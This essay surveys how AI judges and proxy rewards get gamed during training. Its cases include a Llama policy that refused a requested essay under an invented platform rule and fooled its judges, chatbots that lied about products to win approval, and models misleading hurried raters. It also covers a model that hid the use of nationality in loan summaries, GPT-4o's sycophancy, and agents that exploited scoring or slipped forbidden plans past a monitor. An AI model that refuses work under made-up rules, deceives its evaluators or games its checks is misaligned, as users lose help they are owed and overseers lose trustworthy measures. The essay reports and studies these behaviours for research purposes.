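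One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refused and cited a platform rule. It then wrote a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge accepted the invented rule in its reasoning and gave a score of 9. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 examples the researchers inspected.

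The gold judge's prompt already contained defenses against manipulation, because earlier policies had used similar tricks. Adding warnings about this pattern did not help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The policies that started from two other models scored lower on that benchmark.

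### Why the final score can be false

Researchers usually detect overoptimization by looking for a gap between the stand-in's score and the gold judge's. Here there was almost no gap, because the policy had fooled both judges into giving high scores to refusals to write. A developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the small model was becoming an excellent writer.

The deception probably carried over to the gold judge because the reasoning judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them that reasoning, the gold judge's scores rose and fell as usual. Imitation seems to have made the small judges faithful copies that shared the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold judge.

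Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers gave no warning of which outcome to expect. The figures below are on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | What happened to the gold judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
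| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level through deception |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level through deception |

The judge with the highest agreement led to a collapse, and one with the lowest led to a false success. The 738 test examples came from the same collection of ordinary model answers as the judges' training data, so the test can't measure how a judge will respond to a rule that a policy invents after 1,000 steps of training.

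The two deceived judges date from 2025, and current models might detect this particular trick. But a policy with 8 billion parameters fooled a judge with about 120 billion, so being much larger than the policy does not protect a judge from deception. The researchers found the deception by reading the answers.

### Gains that people confirmed

Training or selecting with an AI judge can still produce improvements that people recognize. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans from a 30-billion-parameter model before and after rubric training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70.0% of the time, with a margin of 5.3 points, and the plans' average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The share of rubric items met also rose, from 73.8% to 79.8%. The rubric results and the experts' overall preference moved in the same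 direction, unlike the two AI verdicts in Scale AI's medical run.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a model to talk with people who have dementia. An AI judge scored each conversation with a simulated patient, and the model earned further rewards when the patient became less distressed or less resistant to care. A safety violation canceled all the other rewards. Six caregivers and four experts preferred this model to the alternatives they compared it with. Their preference supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the AI judge contributed.

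Similar evidence comes from search. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to reorder the results of systems entered in a 2024 search competition. The new order was generally better, according to human assessors' relevance labels.

In all three cases, the judge checked something fairly specific, such as a rubric item or whether a passage answered a query. A specific check isn't sufficient by itself, since Scale AI's rubrics were specific too. Limited optimization pressure probably helped in two of the cases. Reordering search results can't create a new text that deceives the judge, and Song and colleagues trained on only 1,000 scenarios, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. People compared finished systems, so their verdicts don't show whether further training would have made the results worse.

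An AI judge that helped produce a real gain can still greatly overstate its size. After the reordering, twelve search systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the AI judge's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. The two sets of labels differed on which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

Adding more AI judges may not restore an independent measure. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a summary of a workshop paper, argues that developers can also train against a group of judges or a varied set of prompts. It recommends checking the AI judge against fresh human judgments for each new round of systems. If a developer trains a reward model on one round's human judgments, those judgments are no longer independent, and the next round needs new ones.

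## Approval given before the consequences are known

A better AI judge can catch a wrong sum or an invented fact because the evidence already exists, but other judgments depend on events that haven't happened yet. If a chatbot advises someone to turn down a job, a person who rates the advice that evening can tell whether it was clear and well argued but not how the decision will turn out, so the rating is partly a forecast.

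Even an honest, competent rater can be a poor stand-in for the later judge, because the rater must forecast how the advice will turn out and bases that forecast partly on the answer being rated. For example, an answer that advises someone to refuse a job can make that advice look wiser by making the job sound worse than it is. Training can therefore raise ratings either by improving the advice or by making raters too hopeful about it.

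More time or skill would help a rater who misreads an answer, but would help much less with judging a forecast, because the missing information isn't in the answer.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbots appeared earlier, proposed collecting the rating after the rater has seen an outcome, even a simulated one. Their argument compares two ways of valuing an answer. The *foresight value* is how well the user expects things to go after reading it. The *hindsight value* is how well things go on average according to a separate simulator, a model that predicts outcomes. In simplified notation,

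$$\text{foresight value} = \sum_s b(s \mid x)\, u(s, a_x),$$

$$\text{hindsight value} = \sum_s w(s)\, u(s, a_x).$$

Here x is the answer, $a_x$ is the decision the user makes after reading it, and u is how good that decision is for the user if the world is in state s. The user's belief, b(s | x), depends on the answer, but the simulator's probability, w(s), does not, so an answer can change its hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

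Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 20% chance that a certain model has it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's estimate of the chance of 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably not" | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
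| "Yes, it has 8K" | 95% | Buys it | 0.90 | −0.60 |

Training on foresight, or approval given before the consequences are known, rewards the false claim that training on hindsight penalizes. This can happen even when the customer is careful, because customers have good reason to be pleased if they believe the chatbot.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise simulated customers. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose what to buy and picked the better of two conversations. It also simulated the outcomes. For each type of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

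They scored each purchase by a fixed rule instead of asking a judge. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

These results are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and DPO trains directly on the comparisons.

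| Training method | When the simulated customer judged | Satisfaction | Purchase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that failed their requirement, since no other result scores below zero. Yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. During training with immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the purchase score fell. Gao and colleagues saw the same divergence between a reward model and a gold judge, but in this experiment the main cause was the limits on what customers could know when they judged.

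Hindsight made the chatbots only modestly useful. A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would score 0, and one that always led them to the cheapest suitable product would score 1. Chatbots trained to recommend restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

The effects also spread beyond shopping. Llama-3-8B scored 57% on a test of spotting false answers before this training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on hindsight.

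### What real shoppers said

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and assigned each one of ten shopping tasks. Half talked to a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained on hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

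| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their first ratings would have seen almost no difference. The first rating had no detectable relationship with the purchase score for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but customers who rated the other chatbot higher at first tended to have made better purchases.

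In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations. In all ten pairs, the majority preferred the same store as the AI customer did, so training on people's immediate judgments would have pushed the model in much the same direction.

The human study is good evidence that the problem also occurs with real people, but weaker evidence of how large it is in ordinary life. Participants spent about five minutes on a requirement the researchers had given them, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. Someone spending $1,400 of their own money might check the product page.

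### When the simulated outcome is wrong

The case for simulated hindsight depends on keeping the simulator independent of the chatbot's answer. A developer can do this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that persuasive wording then can't change the predicted outcome, so even a simulator that makes mistakes gives the chatbot no reason to raise false hopes.

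A simulator that is independent of the chatbot can still be inaccurate. Suppose it gives the television a 40% chance of offering 8K, when the true chance is 20%. Buying it now has a hindsight value of −0.20, so training still rewards honesty. If the simulator puts the chance at 60%, buying has a value of +0.20, and training rewards the false claim. The chatbot can't increase that error by lying more convincingly, but it can learn to recommend the products that the simulator overrates.

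The researchers tested a less accurate simulator by having Llama-2-7B predict outcomes for its own training. PPO training with this simulator gave a purchase score of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the 70-billion-parameter simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback. Moderate inaccuracy therefore did little harm in this task, but the outcome was a simple fact about a product, which is much easier to predict than the effects of medical or career advice.

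The protection disappears if the simulator can read the conversation and treats what the chatbot said as true. The simulator's estimate then rises to 95% along with the customer's, and the hindsight value becomes 0.90, the same as the foresight value. The chatbot's answer can also influence the rater directly, because the rater remembers the conversation when judging the outcome. A rater might forgive a bad purchase because the chatbot was confident and sympathetic.

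Answers can also affect which outcomes the rater sees. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight named only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The customer would learn that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one did too. In another test, showing the rater the facts about every option brought satisfaction and purchase scores closer together. Real customers seldom learn that much about the products they didn't buy.

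A simulation also has to stop somewhere. For rewards that range from 0 to 1, Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier. If γ is 0.9, the greatest possible total reward is 10, and stopping after 50 steps causes an error of at most 0.05. If γ is 0.99, the greatest total is 100 and the error could be as large as 60. The theorem is reassuring about consequences that arrive soon, and says little about slow ones.

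### The argument for judging before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend nearly the opposite for very capable future systems. They worry that a model that takes several steps could learn a plan no human understands, because the plan's outcome happens to score well. In their method, an overseer approves each step based on how useful it seems likely to be, and training never rewards a step for what happened afterward. The model then has no incentive to set up a later success that the overseer wouldn't have expected.

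In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. Rewarding each step separately led to a lower measured reward but better programs.

In another test, the model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on each loan from the summary. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. When they had a fixed copy of the model decide from each summary and rewarded the summary based on that decision's score, the trained model found a disguised way to let nationality affect the decision. This did not happen when the reward for each step came from the approval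 of an AI rater that did not see the result.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a concrete danger of the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues propose. But they say their own method can't fix sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, because a single flattering answer can win approval immediately. Their method leaves the model an incentive to mislead whoever forecasts a step's value. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, partly because it also stops a model from learning good strategies that people don't foresee.

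The two groups worry about different weak points. Hindsight helped the shoppers because they cared about a television's resolution, which the chatbot could not change. In the loan test, the outcome score was a bad stand-in because it rewarded the discrimination that the designers had forbidden. Before choosing hindsight, a developer needs to ask whether the model can tamper with the outcome measure or satisfy it in a way the final judge would reject.

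### Raters who ran out of time

Misreading and misprediction can be hard to separate when raters are in a hurry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), human raters had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. The correct answer was available in principle, from several people who had read the passage without a time limit or from an average of 34 automated tests per programming problem.

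The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on human judgments of similar answers and another trained on general chat preferences. For programming, they used the two easiest tests as the stand-in, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers came from the trained model.

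| Task and stand-in | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests that people tried. Their verdict was therefore also partly a prediction of how the program would behave on all other inputs.

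Reduced effort by the raters doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true verdicts instead, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the stand-ins caused the problem.

### A disputed result

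In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but never the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the passage.

The model in training saw only the opening of each passage because the code cut the text to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When a model can't find the right answer, training can teach it little except persuasion. In repeat runs, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

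Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used the general reward model, this time with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. In another run, they kept the newer model and their other changes but brought back the original faults, hiding the passage from the reward model and cutting it short for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on other details.

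*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, which discusses the same critique, includes a reply from the original researchers defending the setup. They said many companies still shorten texts during training and real raters don't have time to check a long article. The second point fairly describes human raters, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that is supposed to answer questions about it.

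The critics did not repeat the human study, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings. The programming experiment had milder faults, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. So the 2024 figures remain evidence that hurried people can approve more wrong answers after a model trains against a poor stand-in, but they are not good evidence of how often standard training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

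### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known product case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and decided by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

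In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The company said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

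Most of OpenAI's checks on the model had been positive. It did well on sets of test prompts, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' concerns and released the model.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before release.

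The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within days even though it passed checks based largely on immediate approval. It doesn't establish that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI described its assessment as early and said only that each change "may have played a part." It published no comparison between the full update and a version without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

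OpenAI also did not report how users' decisions turned out. It made the decisive judgment itself, after two days of watching how people used the model and what they said about it. Some of the flattery was also visible in the model's responses, where a suitable test could have caught it before release. The case therefore combines missing tests with early approval, whereas Liang and colleagues' experiment isolates early approval.

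### When people don't discover the mistake

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude offer evidence from many more conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier in *Who's in Charge?* to look for chats that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed personal decisions and moral judgments to the model. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in their main sample.

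They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions in ways that didn't reflect their own values. These users had often expressed regret in the same conversation, and a common reaction was "it wasn't me." Some, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted.

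But the share was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, even if they had acted on them. Most people in this group showed no sign of regret. Someone who ends a friendship because of an imaginary conspiracy may remain grateful for the advice that supported it. Waiting longer for a rating won't help unless the person learns what went wrong in the meantime.

These comparisons can't show that the risky answers caused the higher ratings. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky answers and had the reward model choose among up to 32 responses to each. The share of risky answers changed little when the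 reward model had more responses to choose from, according to another Claude model that graded the answers somewhat inconsistently.

That result limits the concern. Users tended to favor the risky conversations, but a reward model built with other goals in mind did not clearly amplify that tendency, and did not correct it either. The researchers call for training that accounts for long-term outcomes.

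### Asking again later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to collect the later judgments that such training would need. When someone finishes a conversation with a chatbot about a topic such as shopping, travel or homework, the extension asks them to rate it. It then monitors their Gmail for a message on the same topic with many of the same words, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about a trip. When it finds one, it shows the original conversation again and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

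Eight people used it for two weeks, producing 182 recorded conversations. They rated 71 of these a second time, an average of 44 hours after the first rating. They lowered their rating of trust in the answer in 32 cases and raised it in eight. They changed their accuracy rating in 23 cases, lowering it in 20.

One participant confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy in an email to colleagues. A colleague replied that the policy was no longer in force. The participant confirmed this elsewhere and lowered the rating. Even a careful reading of ChatGPT's answer would not have revealed the error, but checking another source would have.

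There is too little data to estimate how often people change their minds. The drop in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and the researchers tested five qualities. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and 111 conversations never received a second rating. A matching email also doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice or learned how it turned out.

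Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. A developer would first need far more of them, from people willing to let software examine their conversations and email. The extension keeps browsing records on users' computers and shares the part between the two ratings only with their permission, which makes data collection more acceptable but may leave gaps in the data.

Two days is long enough to try a recipe or hand in an assignment, but career advice can take years to prove right or wrong. A developer who can't wait that long needs statistical evidence that some earlier measure predicts the result.

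## What code maintainers and research experts say when they are asked

Some final verdicts don't take years. A software maintainer can read a proposed change and decide whether to adopt it, and an experienced researcher can say which of two proposals looks more promising. Even a few hundred of their verdicts can show how inaccurate a stand-in is.

### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

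METR ran such a check on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem and writes a change to fix it, and a program grades the change by running tests. In the check, which METR reported in March 2026, four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by AI models, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already adopted.

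The maintainers worked on GitHub, as usual, and METR didn't tell them who had written each change. They may sometimes have guessed who wrote it, or remembered a human change from when the project adopted it. They had no access to the automated checks that usually run alongside a review, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the changes, which made the review more lenient on the AI models' changes than a real one would be.

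The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, depending on the model. Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a program that only runs the code can't detect. Others had worse faults, such as breaking other parts of the project or not fixing the problem at all.

The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its changes that passed didn't do what the problem required. With Claude Opus 4, the main improvement was that fewer changes failed the tests and more fell short only on quality. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

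### How 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human changes, although their own projects had adopted all of them. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for human changes.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, and 60 of its changes pass the tests but the maintainers accept 34. The gap between the two scores is 26 points. The maintainers would accept about 68 of 100 human changes, so the model's adjusted maintainer score is 34/68, or 50%. Every human change passes the tests, so the test score stays at 60% and the gap falls to 10 points.

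Across the five models METR studied, the adjustment reduces the average gap from 34.9 to 24.2 points. The standard error is 2.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Even after the adjustment, about half of the test-passing changes would fail review.

The 68% is rough because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so dividing the 34% in the example by it could give anything from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing this way also requires assuming that maintainers never accept a bad change by mistake, an assumption that isn't necessary in statistical corrections for noisy judges.

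METR also used a measure that depends less on a reviewer's taste. The maintainers estimated how far each change had come toward one they would accept, and about 85% of the human-written changes got at least 80% of the way. By that lower standard, the AI models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so fussiness about finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

### Whether the gap is widening

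METR also found signs that the tests' scores were rising faster than the maintainers' as newer models came out, but this result depends heavily on which data it used:

| Data | Average gap (points) | Yearly change in the gap (points) | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three projects | 24.2 | +9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | +4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
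| Sphinx | 23.3 | +21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | +23.7 | 10.5 |

The gap appears in every row, but the trend reverses for scikit-learn and nearly disappears when GPT-5 is excluded. METR calls the evidence for the trend weak.

A gap measured in percentage points can also widen without the tests becoming any less reliable. If maintainers always accepted 55% of test-passing changes, the gap would be 14 points for a model that passes the tests on 32% of problems and 30 points for one that passes on 66%. The oldest and newest models in the study have roughly these pass rates, so the rise in pass rates alone would produce a trend at least as steep as the one METR measured.

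The study provides little evidence of what the models could do in ordinary use. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025.

The gap also doesn't show that training on tests caused it. Tests like these don't measure readability or adherence to a project's conventions, so a model never trained on tests could also pass them and fail review. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to send maintainers changes from the same model at several points in a training run, much as Gao and colleagues tracked their gold judge's score. METR compared five finished models from two companies, and those models differ in many other ways.

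### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that the maintainers would also have rejected any change that failed the tests. It had them review 31 such changes, and the tests had failed a valid fix on only one of 27 problems. With so few problems, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 19%, and METR had not picked the problems at random.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged the original fix for every problem. But a merge shows only that the original fix was good, and the tests written for it may still reject a different fix that works just as well.

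OpenAI's audits in 2026 found many more flaws. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), the company argued on February 23 that SWE-bench Verified had become a poor measure of leading models, partly because of its tests and partly because of contamination, meaning the models had been trained on the problems. It recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too.

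OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 as broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were broken according to their labels. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

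Many of the broken tasks penalize good work. Their tests require details that the instructions never mention, or their instructions leave out a requirement or point toward the wrong behavior. Other tasks check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests loose enough to accept wrong solutions would explain some of these passes. A model might also match a detail that the tests require but the task doesn't state, by luck or because it saw the original fix in training. Either would raise its score without making it a better programmer.

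Tests that are too strict can harm training as well as evaluation. If only one attempt in eight happens to match a hidden detail, GRPO rewards that attempt strongly, and the policy learns the detail instead of the skill.

### A maintainer's standards without the maintainer

One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026.

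FrontierCode can score a change without a maintainer reading it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 grades a change with hidden tests and a rubric that maintainers wrote. The rubric covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions. These criteria cover the main faults that METR's maintainers complained about, so FrontierCode scores should track their verdicts more closely than test results alone do.

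FrontierCode's criteria are still a stand-in for a maintainer's later judgment. A maintainer who writes criteria in advance has to guess what might go wrong, while one who reads a finished change can object to something nobody had thought of. In Scale AI's medical experiment, that difference was large enough that the same AI judges reversed their preference when they graded without the rubrics. FrontierCode's criteria may work well for models that haven't trained on anything similar, and less well once developers train against rubrics of the same kind. Repeating METR's blind review on changes that score well on FrontierCode would measure how much of the gap between scores and maintainers' judgments remains, and repeating it with later models would show whether the gap returns.

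### Experts who disagree about research

Maintainers judge working code, whereas the experts in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) judged proposals for research that nobody had done yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

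Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only revised scores that researchers had reported strong confidence in. For the final benchmark, they also required the researcher to have scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, each with that one researcher's preference as the correct answer.

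To estimate how well a human expert would do on these pairs, they used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who supplied the answer. Those scores favored the same proposal as the answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures come from unusually clear cases, so they are weak evidence of how reliably an expert could rank an ordinary batch of proposals.

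The best of the AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

Claude had written each proposal in response to a question, and the human researchers were told not to worry about how well a proposal answered it. The models saw the same instructions but often favored the proposal that fitted the question better, which partly explains Fable 5's trouble. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5's accuracy also rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at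 the highest.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will often score several points below 50%, so such a score does not necessarily mean that the model tends to pick the worse research.

A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in all. More time would probably have prevented some disagreements, since 17% came from someone misreading the text. It would have helped less with the 23% that came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work on new cases, because only running the experiment could settle those. The experts' judgments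 were themselves a stand-in for the later outcome of the research, so a model that matched them perfectly would repeat their mistaken forecasts.

### Research with a score to aim at

AI has had more success with safety research when each experiment returns a number. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, in small open models.

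Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran them for about 30 minutes each, and saw how the trained model scored on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a model closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the arithmetic mean is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. The geometric mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents' best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

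These benchmarks are stand-ins for how a model behaves with real users, and the agents were optimizing against them directly. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the methods in ways the agents had not optimized for:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | Top method beat the untrained model on all ten problems | For power seeking and privacy, it was another part of a benchmark the agents had used |
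| Simulated conversations with Petri, an auditing tool | Less misbehavior in almost every comparison | Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the audits |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gains carried over | The largest had 14 billion parameters |
| Tests of knowledge, math and following instructions | All ten reported methods passed, and the researchers discarded methods that failed | A drop of up to about 11 points could pass |

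Together these checks are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of a few tests. A further experiment supports this, since methods that agents had optimized on a single benchmark did not generalize. The fixes probably weakened instruction following. Scores for it fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the check was too imprecise to rule out declines of that size.

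The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, but under uneven conditions. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes a lucky score more likely. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, against 20% for the average human proposal. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

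A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, found agents trying to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, though the monitor could have missed well-hidden cheating.

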